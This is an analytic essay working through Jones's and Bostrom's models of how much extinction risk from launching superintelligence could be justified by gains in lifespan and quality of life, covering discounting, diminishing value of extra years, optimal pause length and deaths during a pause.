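The choice of units should not affect how much risk is worth taking, but it does here because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula treats extinction as equivalent to the survival of one unit of population. If the unit is today's whole population, the present world is worth no more than an empty one, and the planner risks only the value of future growth. If the unit is a single person, the planner has much to lose and little to gain. Applied consistently, the formula would rule out any risk, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the population approaches zero.

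The reported 36% must come from different settings. With N0 set to 1, doubling the population growth rate gives a cutoff of 50% even without any gain in wealth, and infinite consumption can only raise that cutoff.

The 8% comes from a stronger variant in which the value of population has a ceiling, like the utility of consumption. With N0 set to today's population, the world is already so close to this ceiling that additional people add almost no value. In the commentary, the cutoff therefore stays at 8% regardless of population growth. Almost all of that 8% comes from the value of infinite consumption. At γ = 2 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner who ignored population size would accept a risk of 8.6% for infinite consumption alone.

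Neither variant therefore gives a reliable estimate of how much risk a health gain justifies when additional people have diminishing value. That estimate requires a judgement about how much better today's population is than no population, compared with the value of adding more people. Jones can use what people pay for safety to estimate how good a year of life is compared with being dead, but no market price measures how good a world of 8 billion people is compared with an empty one.

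## Bostrom's model: everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which avoids the question of how good a populated world is. He asks whether launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would lengthen or shorten their lives. He compares the choice to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die during the operation, but could gain many healthy years from it and will die before long without it. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who decline to build it will still die of something else.

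Bostrom's simplest version, the go/no-go model, offers a choice like the one in Jones's second model, between launching AI now at a one-time risk of extinction and never launching it. Later versions add the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. All versions use a single number for the quality of a year of life in place of consumption.

### From 40 years to 1,400

The model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference to 40. This slightly understates the years left, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. Using 45 years instead of 40 would only lower the risk cutoff from 97.1% to 96.8%.

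The life expectancy of 1,400 years is based on the death rates of young adults. In developed countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07% for life. At that rate, half of today's population would still be alive after 970 years. A rate of 0.05% would raise life expectancy to 2,000 years, and a rate of 0.08% would lower it to 1,250.

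The main medical assumption in Bostrom's model is a constant death rate, which Jones's model uses only for convenience. For this to hold, AI has to stop the death rate from rising with age, which cures for cancer and heart disease would not do. In November 2026 Bostrom gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years for human lifespans and stressed that it was hypothetical, with no clinical evidence behind it, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

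Bostrom nevertheless calls the assumption conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many deaths unrelated to ageing, such as those from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. He adds that more radical technologies might extend life much further, for example by copying a person's mind into a computer and keeping backups. These are reasons to think people might live longer than 1,400 years once ageing is under control, but they don't make it more likely that AI would bring ageing under control or that the treatment would reach everyone immediately, both of which the go/no-go model assumes.

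Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician and prominent critic of the paper, accepts its medical premise. In *full speed ahead*, he agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds a superintelligence that shares human aims. He instead criticizes Bostrom for considering only people alive today.

### How the model reaches 97%

Let q0 be the quality of a year of life without AI and q1 the quality after AI succeeds. A person's remaining life is then worth q0/m0 without AI and q1/m1 with it, so the general rule, 1 − U0/U1, gives

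risk cutoff = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If AI doesn't change the quality of life, the break-even extinction risk equals the mortality cut, f. If the annual death rate falls from m0 = 1/40 to m1 = 1/1,400, that risk is 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%. Launching AI at that risk gives people a 2.9% chance of living another 1,400 years on average, so their overall life expectancy stays at 40 more years.

Bostrom also calculates the cutoff for better lives and for a much smaller gain of 20 years, which might be all AI could deliver if it did not affect ageing.

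| Quality of a year after AI, compared with today | Cutoff if life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400 | Cutoff if it rises from 40 years to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Doubling the quality of life halves the minimum chance of survival that makes a launch worthwhile. This hardly matters when that minimum is already below 3%, but it matters a great deal in the 60-year case, where it falls from two in three to one in three. Wealth alone could not improve life this much in Jones's model. At γ = 2, it could improve life by at most one-sixth, which would raise the tolerable extinction risk in the 60-year case from 33.3% to 43%. Better health or relief from poverty could improve many lives by more than one-sixth, but Bostrom's factors of two and ten are illustrations, not estimates.

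Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to describe a 97% risk as acceptable. The figure is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions. He was replying to a reader who objected that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people to give the rest very long lives. Bostrom pointed out that the go/no-go model ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people, and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. He also warns in the paper that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

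### Beyond a few centuries, longer life hardly matters

Bostrom's two cases, 60 years and 1,400 years, are far apart, so the next table fills in the range with the same formula. It also adds discounting and assumes that quality of life stays the same. The top row corresponds to the roughly seven extra years that halving death rates might give a population that still ages.

| Life expectancy after AI (years) | No discounting | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
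|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 15% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 60 | 33% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 80 | 50% | 31% | 23% | 17% |
| 200 | 80% | 50% | 36% | 27% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 61% | 44% | 32% |
| No limit | 100% | 63% | 45% | 33% |

Without discounting, doubling the remaining 40 years to 80 justifies a risk of 50%. Going from 80 years to 200 adds 30 percentage points, and the next 1,200 years add only 17. Raising life expectancy tenfold from there, to 14,000 years, would take the cutoff from 97.1% to 99.7%. The increases shrink because a life expectancy of 200 years already requires AI to prevent four-fifths of deaths, which leaves few to prevent.

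So the cutoff would hardly change if 1,400 years is too conservative. It would change much more if AI merely cured some diseases instead of stopping ageing, falling from 97% to perhaps 15%.

Someone who is unsure which of these to expect can average over the possibilities. Suppose a successful AI has a 10% chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves the death rate unchanged. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the cutoff is 77%. Without discounting, therefore, even serious doubts about rejuvenation leave the tolerable risk very high.

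### Discounting lowers the cutoff by half

That conclusion changes completely if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom considers discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%. The cutoff then follows the health-only formula, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ). At 3%:

1. Without AI, the remaining life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 discounted years.
2. With a death rate of 1/1,400, it is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6 discounted years.
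3. The cutoff is 1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44%.

A life 35 times as long is therefore worth only 1.8 times as much. About 95% of the longer life's discounted value comes from its first century, and an AI that abolished death would raise the cutoff by only one more percentage point, to 45%. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the cutoff for a life expectancy of 1,400 years is 61%.

Discounting also makes the cutoff much more sensitive to uncertainty about rejuvenation. With one chance in ten of 1,400 years of life and no gain otherwise, the cutoff is 7% at a discount rate of 3%, compared with 77% without discounting. The 7% cutoff is less than a fifth of what it would be at the same discount rate if rejuvenation were certain, as one would expect when the gain is no longer enormous.

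Haggstrom notes that Bostrom's paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's results for the timing model without discounting, this recommendation appears only where safety research makes no progress. Waiting is then pointless, and the choice is the same as in the go/no-go model. With a discount rate of 1.5% and no improvement in the quality of life, the recommendation at a 95% risk changes from immediate launch to never launching.

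Quality of life, by contrast, matters more with discounting. If a year after AI is twice as good as a year today, the cutoff rises from 44% to 72% at a 3% discount rate, but by only 1.5 points from 97.1% without discounting. If a year after AI is only a sixth better, the cutoff at 3% is 52%. A person who discounts at 3% would therefore gain more from an AI that doubled the quality of life than from one that extended a 1,400-year life indefinitely.

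When the future is discounted, it also matters when people would die without AI. The model's constant death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, but Bostrom puts the actual number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Because real deaths come later than the model assumes, the years that people stand to lose are nearer and are discounted less.

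Suppose instead that today's people have anywhere from 0 to 80 years left, spread evenly, which still averages 40. Their remaining lives are then worth 20.7 discounted years on average, and the cutoff at a 3% discount rate falls from 44% to 36%. The cutoff is 73% for someone certain to live another 10 years and 15% for someone certain to live another 60. Bostrom likewise concludes that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. Without discounting, the same two people would have cutoffs of 99% and 96%, so almost everyone would agree on how much risk to accept.

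### When later years are worth less than earlier ones

All these calculations treat a guaranteed 40 years of life as no better than an even chance of 80, but most people would probably prefer the guarantee. Bostrom says that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and that some would still refuse if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

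He therefore adds a version in which additional life has diminishing value. If x is the amount of life a person gets, its value is proportional to x^(1−k), where k is the curvature. At k = 0 every year counts equally, and a higher k means that the value of extra years falls faster. Bostrom uses the letter γ for this, but it is a different quantity from Jones's γ, which applies to consumption. The cutoff becomes

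1 − (L0/L1)^(1−k)

Here L0 and L1 are the amounts of life without AI and after AI succeeds. With discounting, they are discounted years.

Stronger curvature lowers the cutoff because the launch puts a person's next 40 years at risk in exchange for a chance at later years, which are worth less. At Bostrom's central value of k = 0.26, a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40 years but only about 14 times as valuable, so the cutoff without discounting is 93%, compared with 97% when there is no curvature.

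For a gamble that would double a person's remaining life, the formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 1 − 0.5^0.74, or about 40%. Bostrom's coin flip carries a 50% risk, so it is not worth taking under this model. It would be worth taking only if heads raised the remaining lifespan from 40 years to at least 102.

The next table shows how curvature and discounting combine when the quality of life stays the same.

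| Life expectancy after AI (years) | Neither | Curvature of 0.26 | Discounting at 3% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 26% | 15% | 11% |
| 80 | 50% | 40% | 23% | 17% |
| 200 | 80% | 70% | 36% | 28% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 93% | 44% | 35% |

At this death rate, curvature has much less effect than discounting. In Bostrom's own version with both, life after AI is also twice as good, which raises the tolerated extinction risk from 35% to 61%.

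Bostrom takes the curvature, k, from health economics. Studies of how people value length of life typically find an exponent, 1 − k, between 0.65 and 0.85, which puts k between 0.15 and 0.35. As k rises across this range, the undiscounted cutoff for 1,400 years falls only from 95% to 90%, and the cutoff for doubling one's remaining life from 45% to 36%. He also tries an exponential function, in which the value of extra life approaches a ceiling, and finds broadly similar launch dates. The power function usually fits the evidence better.

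Nobody has lived for several centuries, however, so applying these exponents to a 1,400-year life is a large extrapolation. The coin-flip remark doesn't show how much curvature to assume either. Any curvature above zero implies rejecting an even chance of doubling or dying, but a curvature of 0.26 still implies accepting a 39% chance of immediate death for the same doubling. Many people who would refuse the coin flip would presumably refuse that too.

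Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining life has a curvature of about 0.85. Without discounting, this person's cutoff for 1,400 years is 41%, less than half of Bostrom's 97%. As the curvature approaches 1, the cutoff approaches zero for any finite extension of life, because the formula then makes immediate death infinitely bad. If people are as cautious about their own lives as the coin flip suggests they might be, curvature can matter as much as the discount rate.

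Bostrom describes an extreme form of diminishing value, the "full cup" stance, which holds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. This stance would remove most of the benefit of a 1,400-year lifespan, leaving mainly the better quality of life and the extra years for people who would otherwise die young. It would also make a launch more dangerous for the young, who could lose the years that count most.

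Bostrom argues that the view appeals to people because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. This is good evidence that people still value life well past 70, even in poor health. But the patients were weighing months within a single year, so their answers are weak evidence of how much a person would value a fifth or tenth century of life.

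## Bostrom's model when the launch can wait

The 97% cutoff applies only if people must launch superintelligence now or never. If they can postpone the launch while researchers make AI safer, the risk they should accept is much lower. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

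The "launch cutoff" below is the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than waiting any longer. Launching at a higher risk can still be better than never launching. With a 30% risk, launching today would give people 980 more years of life on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever builds superintelligence. But waiting four and a half years for the risk to fall to 19% would give them about 1,020.

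### Weighing a safer launch against deaths during the wait

The model starts with p0, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety research then lowers this risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The risk after t years is

p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt)

Here r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a share g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly reduction gives r of about 0.105.

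While people wait, they die at the rate m0, which Bostrom again sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. A successful launch lowers the rate to m1, or 1/1,400. With a discount rate of ρ, launching after t years gives people an expected number of discounted life-years equal to

E(t) = [1 − e^(−(m0+ρ)t)]/(m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0+ρ)t) × [1 − p(t)]/(m1 + ρ)

The first term is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, which they get only if they survive until the launch and it succeeds.

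The best time to launch is when the benefit of waiting a little longer equals the harm. Let p be the current risk and V = 1/(m1 + ρ) the value of a person's remaining life after a successful launch. The amounts below are per year of waiting.

1. Safety research raises the chance of success by r × p, which is worth r × p × V.
2. People also get to live that year before taking the gamble. A year of life is worth 1, which equals (m1 + ρ) × V.
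3. On the other side, a share m0 of people die before the launch, and everyone else receives its benefits later. Together these cost (m0 + ρ) × (1 − p) × V.
4. Setting the benefits equal to the costs and cancelling V gives r × p + m1 + ρ = (m0 + ρ) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the launch cutoff:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

This is the health-only cutoff with r added to the discount rate, or f × m0/(m0 + ρ + r). Discounting makes the gamble less attractive by reducing the value of the years people could win, and safety progress does so by letting people take a better gamble later. If safety research makes no progress, r is zero and the formula gives the same answer as the now-or-never model.

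If today's risk is above the cutoff, the best wait is ln(p0/p*)/r years. One reader of Bostrom's paper worried on an online forum that people who repeated the calculation every year would postpone the launch forever. In this model they wouldn't, because the cutoff stays the same while the risk keeps falling towards it. Bostrom does see a practical version of the problem. If the people who control the launch are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting, each new group may put it off again.

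### What a smaller health gain does to the launch date

With safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the launch cutoff is

(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) = 18.6%

At that risk, another year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose their 81% chance of a very long life, which would lower the average person's chance by about two points.

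If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to reach the cutoff. Waiting that long raises people's life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of them die before the launch.

If AI instead only halves the death rate, to 1.25%, the launch cutoff is 0.0125/0.130, or 9.6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% is 15.7 years. The table shows both figures for other rates of safety progress.

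| Yearly fall in risk | Launch cutoff, life expectancy of 1,400 years | Best wait from 50% risk (years) | Launch cutoff, death rate halved | Best wait from 50% risk (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 0 | 50% | no difference |
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 36% | 34 |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 | 9.6% | 15.7 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 | 1.7% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 | 0.5% | 2.0 |

The choice between these two health gains changes the tolerable risk by 47 percentage points if waiting is pointless, by nine points if safety improves by 10% a year, and by less than two points if it improves by 50% a year. The relative difference is about the same in every row because the cutoff is always proportional to the mortality cut, f.

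When waiting is worthwhile, the assumed health gain mainly affects when to launch. Halving the mortality cut halves the launch cutoff, so people must wait for safety research to halve the risk again. That takes about 6.6 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and one year if it cuts it by 50%. A smaller health gain can therefore justify a long delay if safety research is slow. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 47, the launch cutoff at 10% annual progress would be 2.9%, and the best wait would be 27 years if the risk started at 50%.

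The longest waits in the table come at intermediate rates of progress. Fast progress soon makes AI safe enough to launch, while very slow progress isn't worth waiting for if the health gain is large. Bostrom finds the same pattern across a wider range of starting risks. (One entry in his published results is a misprint, as a forum reader discovered. For a 95% starting risk and 1% progress, the best wait is about 31 years, not 14.)

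Discounting matters less once people can wait. At 10% safety progress, a discount rate of 3% lowers the launch cutoff from 19% to 15% and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. The same discount rate cuts the now-or-never cutoff from 97% to 44%. The effect is smaller in the timing model because the discount rate adds only a little to a rate of safety progress that is already above 10%.

If safety progress is very slow, discounting can produce very long waits. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 50% and progress of 0.1% a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model is 142 years. At the model's death rate, only about 3% of the people alive today would still be living by then, and since the model counts only their interests, waiting that long is nearly the same as never launching.

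Better lives after AI would raise the launch cutoff by a limited amount. At 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, making each year after AI twice as good raises the cutoff from 15% to 25%. Even an infinitely good life after AI would raise it only to 34%, because a safer launch would give people a better chance of reaching that life.

Bostrom also combines doubled quality of life with discounting at 3% and his central assumption about the diminishing value of extra years. At 10% safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 20.6%. That risk is close to the 18.6% in the simplest version, because the higher quality of life offsets the other two changes.

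Waiting years past the best launch date reduces life expectancy surprisingly little. A forum reader calculated this for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, without discounting. Life expectancy is then highest, at 1,120 years, after a wait of about eight months. If people gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

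### How fast safety research might reduce the risk

The rate of safety progress, r, affects the launch cutoff more than the choice between Bostrom's health gain and a halving of mortality does. Bostrom tries yearly reductions in risk from 0% to 99% without estimating which is most likely. Nobody has yet measured how much safety research reduces the danger, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on the pace of AI development.

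Gan instead fits a rate to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies proceed at full speed but about 40% if outside assessors cap the risk each company may take. Gan represents the second case as a 12-month pause. At the fitted rate, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger from later AI systems, or about 64% over a year.

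If Bostrom's launch risk fell that quickly, the launch cutoff would be 2.3% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years and 1.2% for a halved death rate. Starting from a 50% risk, the best waits would be 3.0 and 3.6 years, so the assumed health gain would change the launch date by only about eight months. These numbers depend on the group's judgments and on Gan's decision to model the safety rules as a pause. The fitted rate also describes a period when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering, so it may be too high for earlier research.

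### When the death rate changes before the launch

The timing model assumes that people keep dying at 2.5% a year until the launch. If ordinary medicine halved that rate, waiting would cost fewer lives. At 10% safety progress and without discounting, the launch cutoff would be

(0.0125 − 0.0007)/(0.0125 + 0.105) = 10.0%

If m0, the mortality rate without superintelligence, were halved, the best wait at an initial risk of 50% would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3. Assuming that superintelligence only halves mortality has nearly the same effect. In the now-or-never model, halving m0 lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 94%, because people would still gain more than 1,300 years from a successful launch.

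A higher death rate would have the opposite effect. Doubling it to 5% a year would raise the launch cutoff to 32% and shorten the best wait to 4.3 years.

Bostrom studies such changes in a version of the model where the speed of safety research varies. He expects this research to progress fastest once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

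The next table shows the best pauses Bostrom finds if such a system exists today and the five-year phase brings progress of 5% a year. The death rate changes at the start of the pause. All rows assume that extra years have diminishing value and that life after AI is twice as good.

| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
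| Stays at 1/40 | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 26.4 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 43.0 years |
| Doubles to 1/20 | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |

Many of the pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because safety progress slows at those points. The launch cutoff then jumps, so a risk that was worth reducing further a day earlier becomes acceptable. This is one reason a large change in the death rate sometimes leaves the best pause unchanged.

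Bostrom concludes that lower mortality lengthens the pause, but "not dramatically so" at a 3% discount rate. He attributes the limited increase to the early burst of safety progress and to discounting. With ten years of 10% progress before the system is ready, even an 80% starting risk justifies a pause of only 5.2 years if mortality falls, compared with 1.3 years if it doesn't.

The assumption about quality of life also matters a great deal. If medicine has already lowered the death rate to 1/1,400, superintelligence offers no further health gain, and m0 − m1 is zero. Under the simple rule, no risk of extinction would then be acceptable. A launch is still worthwhile in Bostrom's version only because he assumes that superintelligence would make each year of life twice as good. If that assumption is wrong, medical progress would have a much stronger effect than his results suggest.

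Bostrom also considers a case in which people become confident that, without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch might then make sense, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. Five years at the current death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it carry the same total risk of dying as 9.5 years at the current rate. If the current rate is 2.5% a year, about 21% of people would die during the wait, compared with 71% if mortality didn't change.

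Whether 50 years is the right wait depends on how fast safety improves. With a starting risk of 50%, the right wait under the simple rule would be about 32 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and about 53 years if it falls by 5%. In either case, people should start waiting before the treatments arrive, because they already have reason to expect longer lives.

### How likely is longer life without superintelligence?

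Bostrom doubts that weaker AI systems would reduce mortality quickly. New treatments usually must go through long clinical trials, then take more time to reach enough people to affect global death rates. Advances outside medicine would help little, because most deaths come from ageing and disease.

Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes suddenly around the time advanced AI arrives, it is more likely to rise than fall. AI systems weaker than superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones or destabilise politics, and competition over AI could lead to a major war. He considers a breakthrough against ageing more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

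On the forum, DaystarEld objected that Bostrom's paper hardly examines the possibility of longer life without superintelligence. Bostrom tests many rates of safety progress in detail, but he treats this alternative only as a check on his main results. Another reader replied that Bostrom models it directly and finds that it makes the best wait longer. DaystarEld answered that Bostrom shows what would happen if mortality fell but never estimates how likely that is over the next 20 to 40 years.

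DaystarEld is right about the missing estimate, and it could change the result. If there is an even chance that medicine is about to halve the death rate, the average rate people face while waiting is about 1.9%, and the launch cutoff at 10% safety progress is about 15% instead of 19%. Timing also matters, because a treatment that arrives in 30 years would barely change the case for a three-year wait but could make a 15-year wait look much too short.

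In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later. He said such progress had been slow so far, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to place any pause as late as possible, but he gave no probability.

### The death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short wait

The model's constant death rate of 2.5% is reasonable for comparing lifespans but too high for counting deaths in the next few years. With a world population of 8.2 billion, it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, more than three times the actual annual figure of 62 million (0.76% of the population).

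Bostrom doesn't calculate a launch cutoff from the actual death rate, but his formula makes it easy to do so. At 10% safety progress and without discounting, it gives

(0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.105) = 6.1%

So if today's risk were 10%, people should wait for it to fall further, whereas with Bostrom's death rate they should launch immediately. The cutoff falls from 19% to 6% even though the assumed health gain is still very large, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success.

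The 6% applies only to short waits. A starting risk of 50% would take about 20 years to fall to 6%, and by then today's population would be much older. Its death rate would have risen well above 0.76%, because the model counts only people who are already alive, so newborns don't lower the average.

A rough correction lets the death rate start at 0.76% and rise by about 3.7% a year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is then about 15 years and the risk at launch is about 10%, compared with Bostrom's 9.4 years and 19%. The difference comes only from moving deaths to more realistic dates. The exact numbers would depend on the ages of the world's population and on future medical progress.

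Individual death rates vary widely around this average. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so m0 − m1 and the launch cutoff are both zero. This person would gain centuries of life from superintelligence, but would lose almost nothing by waiting another year for a safer version. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should launch immediately at any risk up to 48%, even if safety improves by 10% a year.

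## Health gains that arrive late, and deaths during a pause

Bostrom and Jones both assume the death rate falls as soon as AI succeeds, although even a superintelligence's treatments might need clinical trials and take years to reach everyone. If the health gain takes years to arrive, people still face the whole extinction risk at the start, and some die before the treatments are ready.

### The cutoff when death rates fall later

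Neither Jones nor Bostrom calculates a cutoff for this case, but the health-only formula extends to it. Let D be the number of years between a successful launch and the fall in the death rate from m0 to m1, and suppose that AI doesn't change the quality of life.

1. Without AI, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(ρ + m0) discounted years, as before.
2. With AI, people who survive the launch spend the next D years at the old death rate. Those years are worth [1 − e^(−(ρ+m0)D)]/(ρ + m0).
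3. After that, the death rate is m1 and the rest of life is worth 1/(ρ + m1). Allowing for deaths and discounting during the delay reduces this to e^(−(ρ+m0)D)/(ρ + m1).
4. Dividing the total with AI by the value without it gives 1 + x, where x = e^(−(ρ+m0)D) × (m0 − m1)/(ρ + m1).
5. The general rule, 1 − U0/U1, then gives

risk cutoff = x/(1 + x)

Here x is the proportion by which a successful AI raises the value of a person's remaining life. At Jones's rates, x is 0.005/0.015, or one third, if the health gain is immediate. A 20-year delay multiplies x by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, which reduces it to 0.22. The cutoff is then 0.22/1.22, or 18%, compared with 25% without a delay.

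| Assumptions | No delay | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Delay that halves the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: 1% death rate halved, ρ = 1% | 25% | 21% | 18% | 13% | 42 years |
| The same, but AI abolishes death | 50% | 45% | 40% | 31% | 55 years |
| Bostrom: 40 years to 1,400, no discounting | 97% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 143 years |
| Bostrom: 40 years to 1,400, ρ = 3% | 44% | 31% | 21% | 8% | 19 years |

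A delay of 20 years hardly matters in Bostrom's undiscounted case, even though 39% of people die before the treatments arrive. The other 61% go on to live 1,400 years on average, so a successful launch gives the average person about 865 years instead of 40. At a discount rate of 3%, an immediate cure adds only 14.4 discounted years to the 18.2 that people have without AI, and a cure 20 years later adds 4.8.

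The table therefore gives another reason to be wary of the 97% figure. The cutoff stays near that level despite long medical delays only because the calculation gives full weight to centuries of life in the distant future. For someone who discounts at 3%, the date of the health gain matters much more than its size. Waiting 20 years for the treatments lowers the cutoff by 23 percentage points, while replacing a life expectancy of 1,400 years with an endless life would raise it by only one point.

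Delayed health gains lower the cutoff in Jones's full model, which includes growth, much as they lower his health-only cutoff. If AI raises growth to 10% at once but takes 20 years to halve the death rate, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 22.6% instead of 29.0%. With a 40-year delay it is 17.5%, still more than three times the 4.9% cutoff for growth alone.

Nobody knows how long the delay would be, and this uncertainty raises the cutoff. If the treatments have a constant 5% yearly chance of arriving, so the average wait is 20 years, the cutoff at Jones's rates is 19%, compared with 18% for a fixed wait of 20 years. With Bostrom's rates and 3% discounting, the cutoff is 27%, compared with 21%. Treatments that arrive early help more people, and discounting reduces their value less, so they more than make up for equally likely late ones.

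### Who would live to see a late cure

Assuming a constant death rate exaggerates the effect of a delay, because people in the model die too soon. If the remaining lifespans of people alive today were instead spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, only a quarter of them would die in the first 20 years. At a 3% discount rate, a 20-year delay would then lower the cutoff from 36% to 23%, compared with a fall from 44% to 21% in the table.

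The delay also changes who should accept the most risk. At a 3% discount rate, an old person certain to live only another 10 years without AI would accept a 73% risk for an immediate cure. If the cure takes 20 years, this person would die before it arrived, so their cutoff falls to zero unless AI also improves the years they have left. The cutoff for someone certain to live another 60 years is about 15% in either case.

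Delays in health gains weaken Bostrom's prioritarian argument for launching sooner. Prioritarianism holds that benefits to the worst-off should count for more than equal benefits to others. Sick, old and poor people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and less time to wait for a safer one, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom notes that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The argument works only if the treatments reach these groups quickly. If treatments reached poor countries 20 years after rich ones, people there would bear the full risk of the launch for a much smaller benefit.

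### Counting the deaths during a pause

A pause before the launch also delays the health gain, but it postpones the extinction risk too and gives researchers time to reduce it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best as long as the risk can still fall, although his model leaves this option out. A simpler way to weigh a pause than Bostrom's timing model is to compare the number of people who would die during it with the number of lives that a lower risk would save.

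A widely discussed example of such a count comes from an online debate in 2025. The debate started from *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nanda on how to present effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Nanda argues that a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a person's lifetime, together with a 0.1% chance of a biological one, is enough to justify the movement's main priorities. An opponent of delaying AI replied that a risk of roughly this size would not justify a long pause, at least for the people alive today.

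The reply assumed that a ten-year pause would cut the extinction risk from 2% to 1%. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035. At an average of 68 million a year, 680 million people would die during the pause, or 8.3% of the world's population. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point would save 1% of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million lives in expectation. If AI medicine could have prevented all 680 million deaths, the pause would lose about eight times as many lives as it saves.

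To break even, a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by 8.3 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk starts at 2%. If AI would have prevented only half of the deaths, the break-even is about 4.1 points. A two-year pause would lead to about 126 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and it breaks even at 1.5 points, so halving a 2% risk would not be enough. A pause of less than about 16 months would more than break even if it could halve the risk in that time.

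This count slightly misstates the cost, because some of the people who die during a pause would have died in an immediate launch anyway. If d is the share of people who die during the pause and p0 is the risk today, the share of today's people who survive is 1 − p0 with an immediate launch and (1 − d) × (1 − p1) with a later launch at risk p1. The pause saves lives if it lowers the risk by more than

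(1 − p0) × d/(1 − d)

A ten-year pause would have to reduce the risk by 8.1 percentage points if the risk starts at 10%, 7.2 if it starts at 20% and 4.5 if it starts at 50%. If today's risk is below 8.3%, even such a pause that eliminated it would lead to more deaths than it prevented. These figures still assume that AI would prevent every death as soon as it was launched.

### A death postponed by seven years

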